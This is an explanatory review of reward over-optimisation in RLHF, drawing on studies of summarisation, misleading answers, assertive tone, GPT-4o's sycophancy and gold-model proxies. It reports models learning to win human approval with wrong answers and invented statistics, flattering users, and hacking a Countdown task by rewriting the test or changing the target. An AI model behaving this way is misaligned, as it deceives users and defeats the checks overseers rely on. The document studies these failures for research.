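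Labels from inattentive raters can still be informative, but more of them are needed. If β falls to a tenth of its previous value, finding out which of two responses is better takes about 100 times as many labels. At β = 0, the labels carry no information about quality.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to work out what the person wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

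A rater who always picks the longer answer might want long answers and choose them competently. The rater might want correct answers and mistake length for correctness. Or the rater might want short answers and always choose the opposite of what they want. The third explanation is absurd, but it is barely more complicated than the first, since it only reverses both what the rater wants and how they choose. The second is the most believable but probably the most complicated, because it must specify when length misleads people and by how much. If we prefer simpler explanations, we will therefore favour the first, in which the rater makes no mistakes.

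Parts of this argument are informal. The measure of an explanation's simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are complicated. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. In the tax example, we assume that hardly anyone wants to fill in the wrong box, a very safe assumption that didn't come from the ratings.

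Ratings can still reveal part of the label error, because contradictory ratings can't all be right. If the greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100 has a single intended quality, those ratings are wrong by at least 30 points on average, whatever that quality is. Errors that people make consistently don't produce contradictions, so this check misses them. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant.

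### A perfect proxy for ratings

Optimising a policy for ratings also selects for whatever inflates them, so label error grows during training. It would matter less if it stayed constant. The noise model from the previous section applies here too, with the rating replacing the proxy score and intended quality replacing the gold score. If quality and label error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in ratings is a gain in quality, even if the proxy predicts the ratings perfectly and the first gap is zero.

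If the responses that look best are worse than average, quality can fall while ratings rise. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Human ratings would have shown steady progress on this task. Better reward models, more labels and new rounds of labelling all help a proxy match the ratings, so they can't correct this kind of failure unless the ratings improve.

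### Could people's preferences simply be the standard?

Some would object that a good response is simply one that people prefer, so the second gap doesn't exist. This is plausible for matters of taste, because if readers enjoy a poem, it is hard to say what fact about its quality they could have missed.

For the tax question, the objection depends on which preferences count. If the standard is the choice people made in 50 seconds, the labels have no errors by definition, but then the long answer with the wrong box is better. Few people would accept that, and neither would the rater after the tax office pointed out the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about revealed preference, the practice in economics of inferring what people want from what they choose. They argue that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

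The more defensible version makes informed preference the standard, meaning what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This is close to how Xing defines the target of reward learning. It gives intended quality a clearer meaning, but the second gap remains, as the difference between the ratings people gave and the ratings they would have given with more information, which can't be calculated from the original ratings alone.

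One problem with informed preference is that it may depend on what people hear first. Their answers can depend on the order of the questions, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that in many areas people have no preference until someone asks, so for those questions the second gap may have no definite size. This is a reason to be careful about measuring it, but the wrong box on the tax form is still a clear error, because any reasonable way of informing the rater leads to the same verdict.

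Another objection is that researchers already define a reward model's scores as the truth, so they could just as well define a human panel's ratings as the truth. This is correct, and doing so is a good way to study the first gap. The panel's ratings would also be closer than a reward model's scores to the judgements developers care about.

But the human panel is also a stipulated standard. Dubois and colleagues chose their 16 crowdworkers from 34 candidates, keeping those who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. This is sensible quality control, but it means the researchers' own judgement helped define "human preference". Readers can easily mistake the panel's preferences for real quality, which they are unlikely to do with a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores, even though the experiment sets label error to zero in both cases.

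Researchers can estimate the first gap from human ratings if they pay for enough of them, fix the panel and accept an assumption about units. To estimate the second gap, they need evidence from outside those ratings. For the tax question, that could be the official instructions, or a second judgement from the same raters after they have seen the form. If the raters then switch to the short answer, the switch is evidence of label error rather than just a change of mind, because we have an independent reason to trust the second judgement more.

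## What do human ratings show, and what do they miss?

New human ratings of an optimised policy's responses are expensive to collect, but they can show whether the proxy's scores still match people's judgements. If the tasks have known answers, researchers can also check whether those judgements are correct.

### Summaries that people liked less

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper, includes an early over-optimisation curve with people as the gold scorer. The researchers trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written themselves.

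Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation continued, people's preference for them fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

Three policies trained against this reward model, with penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting model. The team also printed summaries from a policy at about 250 nats. OpenAI wrote in its later post on Goodhart's law that reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats in settings such as summarisation before the true objective declined. This is only a rough guide. The team's final policies, trained against newer reward models, were 14 and 18 nats away. 61% of the time, people preferred the summaries from the policy at 18 nats to the Reddit users' own summaries.

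At 250 nats, the failure was obvious to any reader. For a Reddit user's complaint about a broken fridge, the policy generated a summary in which the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair. The summary also included three question marks and some swearing, and it ended with "pls halp". The policy used much the same wording for posts about a man who wanted to learn gymnastics and a dispute over a roommate's rent. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

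The reward model had not been trained on anything like this. The furthest any optimised policy in its training data had moved from its starting model was 3.2 nats, for a best-of-63 policy. The failure therefore fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that proxies make large errors on unfamiliar responses. To train the next reward model, the team added more than 8,000 comparisons of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19 nats.

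Human ratings can also show which of several proxies best withstands optimisation. The team had people judge best-of-*n* summaries, with *n* up to 2,048, selected by reward models or by ROUGE, an older automatic score that measures overlap with a reference summary. People's preference peaked at a smaller *n*, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward models. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on demonstrations, but on only about 50%, which is chance level, for summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

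### Noise and the number of points

Individual judgements in this project were noisy. When two labellers compared the same pair of news summaries, they chose the same one 66.9% of the time. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better and that every labeller independently identifies it with probability *p*. Two labellers then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 66.9% implies that *p* is 0.79, so about one label in five is wrong. On Reddit posts, labellers agreed on 70.8% of pairs from a model trained only on demonstrations and on 60.4% of pairs from the policy trained by reinforcement learning. The second figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the drop could be due to chance. It could also be that an optimised policy's summaries are harder to tell apart.

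Random mistakes flatten a curve, but they don't move its peak if they are equally common for every policy. A gradual change in the labellers' standards could move the peak. The researchers checked for this by including, in most batches, comparisons between an unoptimised model's summaries and the Reddit users' own. The share of labellers preferring each stayed roughly constant.

The small number of points is a bigger limitation. Each point on the curve needs its own trained policy and set of comparisons, and the project's training data alone took thousands of hours of labelling. A handful of points can show that preference rises and then falls, but can't locate the peak precisely or distinguish similar formulas for the curve.

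### A second reward model as a check

OpenAI also measured a human curve for WebGPT, its question-answering system. People compared best-of-n answers from the largest model with the same model's ordinary answers, and at *n* = 64 they preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. Answers from reinforcement learning against the same reward model were preferred 58% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these are gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from best-of-n policies and from models trained to imitate people, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve stops at 3.2 nats, so it was unlikely to show a decline like the one in the summarisation project.

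The researchers thought the validation reward model described earlier predicted human preferences well only for policies that had not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Bai and colleagues (2022) also held out a second reward model trained on separate human data.

A second reward model can expose only the errors it doesn't share with the proxy. In the earlier noise model, suppose the human rating is the target, and the rating and the proxy's error each have a variance of one. Suppose also that the second model's error has the same variance, half of which comes from errors the two models share. If selection raises the proxy score by 2 points, it raises the second model's score by 1.5 points on average and the human rating by only 1. The second model therefore reveals half of the 1-point gap between the increases in proxy score and human rating, and it would reveal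 none of it if the two models made exactly the same errors.

Two reward models trained on different parts of one dataset probably share many errors. If the labellers favoured long answers, both models will score them too highly, and neither will have been trained on text from a policy 250 nats from the initial one. New human ratings would expose the strange summaries that policy produces, but not the preference for length if the new raters share it.

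Raters may favour longer summaries. In the summarisation project, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labellers then compared the two versions. They preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer than the original but only 76% of the time when it was shorter. However, the edits that added text may have been better. Nobody can tell from the comparisons alone, because there is no independent record of which version was better.

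### Wrong answers that earn approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes a model's answers better or only more convincing.

One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages around 5,000 tokens long. The policy had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answers. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for its problem, 34 on average.

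The policies had 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they studied how people check code. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest official tests.

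They then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers to questions and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the code on tests they wrote. All evaluators had completed a training round and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

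Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings, but approval did.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

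Accepting more wrong answers raises both approval and the raters' error rate, while rejecting more right ones raises the error rate but lowers approval. Correctness hardly changed, and for programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs.

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 points to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing, while their approval rate rose by only 6.0 points. This implies that the share of all answers they wrongly accepted rose by about 11 points and the share they wrongly rejected rose by about 5.

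The gap between human ratings and correctness therefore grew during training. Correctness did not fall, so this is not over-optimisation by the definition above. But a developer who tracked only human ratings would have thought the model was improving, although its correctness had barely increased.

By a rough calculation, the main result is too large to be chance. The researchers calculated how often raters approved wrong answers from the questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, about 100 per setting. With one verdict per answer, the standard error of each difference is about 7 points, and the differences range from 18 to 24 points. The 6-point rise in approval, however, could be chance.

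Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. The students didn't try less hard on programs from the trained policy. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each one, compared with 540 seconds before RLHF, and wrote slightly more tests.

One programming problem shows how the evaluators went wrong. The original policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was neatly organised. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8%. Its nested loops were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on writing tests, and the program passed them all.

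Both versions of the policy invented evidence when answering the questions, but the trained version's evidence was more believable. In one case, the trained version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely, whether they earn the reward by being right or by looking right, so none of this requires the policy to intend to deceive anyone. The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here the probe did little better than guessing.

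### Training on correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, so the training method could improve the policies, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved increased much less than it had with the proxies. This suggests that the proxies' flaws, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made wrong answers more convincing.

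The control also shows an error in the opposite direction. On the questions, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not encourage the policy to argue better. Evaluators found its arguments unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which did not count as approval. A developer who used approval to choose between the policies would have picked the one that had barely improved, even though the other was right more often.

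### Time limits, proxies and model size

The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They had to search the passage for the relevant part or trust the argument, and even before RLHF they were wrong more than 40% of the time. More time would presumably have prevented many of the mistakes, since people with no time limit had established the right answers.

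The result therefore applies to hurried ratings, but most ratings are hurried. The amount the AlpacaFarm researchers paid per comparison covers less than a minute of a rater's time. The programming evaluators also had much more time. They used more than nine of their ten minutes on average and could run the code, yet approval rose most on their task.

The choice of proxies is another reason for doubt, because in programming the researchers designed the reward to imitate how evaluators checked programs. It is therefore not very surprising that the policy learned to pass those checks. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators, while the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness was 0.49. But the control shows that a developer who rewarded programs for passing all the tests would not have had this problem.

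The paper's list of training data gives the task-specific reward model's input for the questions as the question, the options and the argument, with no mention of the passage. If the input didn't include the passage, the reward model couldn't check quotations against it and could only reward arguments that sounded right. A reward model with access to the passage might have produced a smaller effect.

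Larger models could make the problem better or worse. A 7-billion-parameter model often can't find the right answer, so its easiest way to earn more reward may be to argue more convincingly. A stronger model might earn the same reward by being right, but its mistakes might be harder to find, even for an expert with plenty of time. An experiment with two small models can't show which effect would be larger.

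### Assertive answers

Confident wording can mislead raters even when nobody has trained a policy on their ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. One group looked for errors and could check facts on Google or Wikipedia, while another rated overall quality. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

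| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. The error rate the researchers found rose from 12.5% to 24.6%, which could be chance because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction. The difference between the crowdworkers' and researchers' figures for assertive answers is far too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased.

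Time pressure probably contributed too. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error. At the median wage of just over £13 an hour, this means they spent less than three minutes per pair.

Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality ratings. Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68, and the models given the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings. The correlation doesn't prove that tone changed the ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident, and the cautious instruction made models refuse far more often. In a separate analysis, refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

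If raters reward confident answers and miss the errors in them, training on their ratings should make policies more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence of this. They compared Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same rated quality, the Llama model was more assertive. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

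### The GPT-4o update

Flattery is harder to test for than an incorrect program because there is no answer key. This made the April 2025 update to GPT-4o difficult to judge before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

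In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. But it published no experiment that removed only the new thumbs-up signal from the update, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

Before release, the model did well in tests of its behaviour on fixed sets of prompts. The A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to earn.

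The expert testers were mainly concerned about a change in tone and style, and they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It chose to follow the positive results from users over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use, internal signals and user feedback had shown OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback had contributed to the problem, but it also helped to expose it. OpenAI has not published the feedback that led it to withdraw the update, so it is unclear what users noticed that the A/B tests had missed.

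OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy one flattering reply but be worse off after weeks of having doubts confirmed or impulsive plans encouraged, and a thumbs-up on a single reply can't record that later harm.

OpenAI could also judge the behaviour against its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. The spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the company could treat it as a fault even though users had liked it. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, invite some users to try new versions early, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. The last change matters most for faults that nobody has named yet, because testers who could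 say only that the tone was wrong would not have known to write a test for sycophancy.

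## Does a model standing in for people behave as people do?

Results from a gold reward model apply to human labellers only if the two respond to optimisation in similar ways. Counting how often the model and people prefer the same response is not enough to show this, because a model can agree with people about as often as they agree with one another and still produce a curve with no peak.

### The same methods with human and simulated labels

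In 2023, Dubois and colleagues directly tested whether simulated labellers could replace crowdworkers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. They labelled the pairs in three ways and trained a reward model on each set of labels. They then optimised against each reward model by reinforcement learning, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains a model on its own best-of-n responses. Each source of labels also judged the results against answers from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

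One set of labels came from crowdworkers, and another came from GPT-4 with a single prompt and random sampling switched off. The third came from a pool of 13 simulated annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two included an instruction to prefer long or short responses. The researchers reversed 25% of the pool's training labels at random but left its evaluation labels alone, because uniform noise doesn't change which policy ranks higher.

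| Source of labels | Agreement with the majority of three people | Variability | Win rate as optimisation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | Rises, then falls |
| 13 simulated annotators | 65% | 0.26 (0.43 with reversed labels) | Rises, then falls |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.1 | Keeps rising |

GPT-4's verdicts matched people's but were less than a third as variable. Variability here is how often one verdict differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

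A researcher who relied on the single GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that developers can safely optimise for much longer than they really can, and would have ranked best-of-1,024 far above reinforcement learning. With human labels and human judges, however, reinforcement learning had the higher win rate, at 55% compared with 51% for best-of-1,024.

### Why agreement did not predict the curve

The agreement figures use the majority vote of three people, which is noisy. Suppose most people prefer one response in each pair, and each person independently picks it with the same probability. Agreement of 66% then implies that one person picks the popular response 74% of the time and the majority of three picks it 83% of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-4 picks it about 73% of the time. So GPT-4 and a typical person pick the less popular response about equally often. But a second person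 would do so on different pairs, whereas asking GPT-4 again would mostly produce the same verdicts.

When GPT-4 supplies both the training labels and the final judgement, a verdict that most people would reject counts as correct both times, so it can't contribute to a decline in the measured score. GPT-4's labels are also easy for a reward model to learn because few of them contradict each other. Human labels contradict each other often, so the same number of them produces a less accurate reward model, with more errors for the policy to exploit.

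Dubois and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the noise under best-of-n. Reversed labels produced most of the over-optimisation. Without them, the win rate kept rising, even with all 13 annotators. However, they had tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest share that produced over-optimisation. The pool's peak is therefore partly a result of tuning and should not count as a successful prediction of the human peak.

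Noise isn't necessary for over-optimisation either. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels and still saw gold scores fall, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found over-optimisation against single proxies both with and without 25% label noise. The proxies in those two experiments were smaller than the gold models, often much smaller, which gave them another source of error. The reward models of Dubois and colleagues had 7 billion parameters, as many as the policy. With such capable proxies and clean labels, a peak may lie beyond the range they tested.

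A simulator can also reproduce the human curve without teaching a policy what people like. The results below show how people judged policies trained on each kind of label.

| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44% |
| Trained on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |
| Trained on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Trained on human labels | 55% |

Training on the labels that reproduced the peak did not produce a model that people preferred to the starting model, while training on the labels that failed to reproduce it achieved about half of the possible improvement. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

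The policies also changed in different ways. With human labels, the average answer grew from 278 characters to 683 after 40 steps of reinforcement learning, then shrank to 624 by step 80. With the noisy pool, it reached 638 characters by step 20 and 863 by step 80. A stronger preference for longer responses doesn't easily explain the difference, because the simulated annotators chose the longer response 64% of the time and people chose it 62% of the time. The runs used different KL penalties, which may account for some of the difference. Still, two win-rate curves can have the same shape while the policies are failing in different ways.

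### Errors that the gold model and proxy share

A gold model can make optimisation look safer than it is because it lacks noise. It can also do so because reward models are substantially correlated with one another, which Gao and colleagues list as a reason their results might not transfer to people. All their reward models, gold and proxy, used the GPT-3 architecture.

A gold model, like a held-out second reward model, can reveal only the errors it doesn't share with the proxy. If both overrate padded answers, the measured gap will be smaller than it would be if people judged the answers. The gold score may also peak too late, or never fall, because the gold model keeps rewarding padding.

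Any proxy copies some errors from its labels, whether the labels come from a model or from people. If the proxy and the gold scorer come from the same model family, both may also fall back on tendencies from their shared pretraining when they score responses unlike the labelled ones. Human labellers don't share that pretraining, so a proxy's errors on unfamiliar text are less likely to match theirs.

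Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In one collection of 349 models, sharing a developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. These were general language models, not reward models, but developers build reward models from such models.

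Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* gives the usual reason, that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. A small proxy can't fully imitate a large gold model, just as no reward model can fully imitate people. Using a larger gold model is a sensible way to ensure that the proxy makes some mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the gold model will detect them.

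The evidence is mixed on whether a difference in size between the gold model and the proxy reduces the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models of similar size agree more on wrong answers, which favours a large difference. But it also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so a better gold model may share more of them with a good proxy. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) examined poor responses that a Llama-based reward model had overrated. People recognised 83% of them as worse, while a much larger Llama judge recognised only 24%. However, the same judge did about as well as people on the mistakes of two other reward models.

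Using different model families for the gold model and the proxy is a more direct precaution. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the gold model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model from AlpacaFarm and the proxies came from the Pythia family. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* used a gold model based on Llama 3, with a GPT-2 proxy and two smaller Llama-type proxies. Over-optimisation appeared in both papers, so it doesn't depend on the gold model and proxy coming from the same base model. But neither paper repeats an experiment with only the gold model's family changed, so neither isolates the effect of family. Different families may also have learned from much of the same text.

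### A gold scorer for fiction

Raychev and colleagues drew the gold scorer, the proxy judges and the policies from the Qwen3 family. The gold scorer was the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and the judges had 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose between them, and a DPO update made the chosen story more likely. Each judge saw the stories in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if its two verdicts cancelled out. They measured the policy's gold rating every 10 steps, usually for about 460 steps.

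The study compared judges that answered immediately with judges that wrote out their reasoning first. The immediate judges were trained to imitate the gold scorer's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. Any difference between them could therefore come from the training method instead of the reasoning.

On pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges matched the gold scorer more often than the immediate judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold score. The average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 67% of direct comparisons, though in three of the eight the difference could be chance. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, losing an average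 of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with immediate judges.

The same reversal occurred between two checkpoints of one reasoning judge. The judge matched the gold scorer on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step checkpoint produced the better policy.

A judge's accuracy on human stories doesn't cover the unfamiliar stories that an optimised policy writes, and it counts all mistakes equally. Scattered mistakes push the policy in many directions and partly cancel out, but if the judge always overrates the same opening line, the policy moves steadily towards that line. Raychev and colleagues show mathematically that two judges with the same error rate can change a policy in different ways, but they didn't measure which mistakes caused the differences in their own runs.

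Another possible explanation is that the gold scorer resembles the immediate judges. Like them, it answers immediately, and it was trained in a similar way. The researchers suggest that as stories become less familiar, fine-tuned judges may drift back towards the preferences of the models they started from. If the gold scorer and the immediate judges drift in the same direction, the gold scorer will give higher ratings to policies trained by those judges, even if readers wouldn't like their stories more. The researchers propose testing this by comparing the gold scorer with its original 32-billion-parameter model on human stories and on policy stories from early and late in training. They have not run this test, and even a clear result would not show what readers prefer.

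For these reasons, Raychev and colleagues don't call their gold scorer a measure of human quality. Nobody had asked the Reddit users who voted to compare the two stories in a pair. The scorer's 79% agreement with the votes also applies only to human stories, so it is little evidence that the scorer is reliable on stories from an optimised policy. When the gold rating falls, the stories may have become worse, or they may have become a kind of story that the scorer can't rate reliably.

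Readers would probably object to repetition that the gold ratings allowed. In the runs where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories written at the immediate judge's gold peak began with the same line. The gold scorer compares two stories at a time, so repetition across prompts can't directly lower a policy's rating, but someone reading a collection of the stories would soon notice it.

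The researchers also tried a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They gave it 40 pairs of stories from each of two of the matched comparisons, using the policies at their gold peaks. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the immediate judge in 42 of 80 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). This result can't settle which kind of judge trains better policies.

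The check is more informative about the size of the advantage. In the same two comparisons, the gold ratings differed by 135 and 269 points, which imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins out of 80, whereas the new judge gave 42. The comparison is rough because the gold ratings are uncertain and the new judge used different instructions, including one not to favour length. But if the results from two models in one family differ this much on the size of an improvement, there is little reason to expect people's judgements to match either.

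### What carries over to people

The rise and fall of the gold score is the result most likely to carry over to people. It occurs with human labels in the AlpacaFarm experiment and in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, and with gold models of several sizes and families. But a policy that never declines under a very consistent gold model may still decline under human judgement, because the single GPT-4 prompt showed no decline where human labels did.

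More checks with people would help, but researchers often use models in place of people for these checks too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes an experiment outside the gold-model setting, with GPT-4o emulating human evaluators. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a win rate against the starting model of 51% after 79 steps and 47% after 158. The drop fits the usual pattern, but it is evidence about GPT-4o's preferences.

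Some rankings of methods also stay nearly the same when a model replaces people. Across all the systems that Dubois and colleagues compared, the rankings from the noisy pool and from people had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. This figure includes easy cases, such as GPT-4 against a LLaMA model with no instruction training. Among the six models the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94. The only difference was a swap between two neighbouring models with similar win rates, trained on 10,000 and 52,000 demonstrations. A gold model is therefore useful for separating good methods from bad ones, provided that its noise resembles people's. It is less useful for choosing between close competitors or, as the fiction experiments suggest, between proxies that differ in how much they resemble the gold model.

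The location of the peak probably doesn't carry over from simulated labels to human ones. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, reinforcement learning peaked after 40 to 80 steps with both, but Dubois and colleagues had set the KL penalty ten times lower for the simulated labels, at 0.002 instead of 0.02, so the same number of steps need not mean the same KL distance. They found more generally that suitable training settings differed between human and simulated feedback. Over-optimisation also became more severe as they reversed more labels, so a different choice of noise could have moved the peak. The peak can move even when the gold scorer and the proxy stay the same. With one reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of training.

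The size of the gap is the least transferable result. Shared errors and a gold model that is more consistent than people both make the measured gap too small, while too much artificial noise could make it too large. With reversed labels, the variability of the simulated pool was 0.43, compared with 0.35 for humans. These errors don't cancel predictably, so correcting for them would require human ratings of the optimised policy's responses, which the gold model was meant to make unnecessary.

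## What serves as the gold scorer in current training?

Some researchers still train a gold scorer or borrow a trained one. Raychev and colleagues trained their own for fiction. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold reward models and checked them against judges from other families to limit shared errors. Among other studies from 2026, some instead build a task in which a program can check the truth exactly, even when the policy has found a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Others grade the policy's responses with a stronger LLM judge that plays no part in training.

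### A task with an exact answer

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small programming task based on the arithmetic game Countdown. The model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It gets one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with a test that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can change either.

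The proxy is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The truth, which training never uses, is 1 if the arithmetic is right for the original numbers and target and 0 otherwise. A response with a proxy of 1 and a truth of 0 has earned the reward without solving the problem, which the researchers call reward hacking. A program can count every case.

One problem asks for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model instead changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175. Another left the answer blank and rewrote the test so that it always passed.

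Because both scores are 0 or 1, the proxy-gold gap needs no rescaling. Averaged over many responses, it is

$$\text{gap}=\Pr(\text{proxy}=1,\ \text{truth}=0)-\Pr(\text{proxy}=0,\ \text{truth}=1).$$

The first term is the hacking rate. The second term should be close to zero, because correct arithmetic fails the test only if the model has damaged one of the files. If 70% of responses pass and 60% are correct, about 10% are hacks.

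The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

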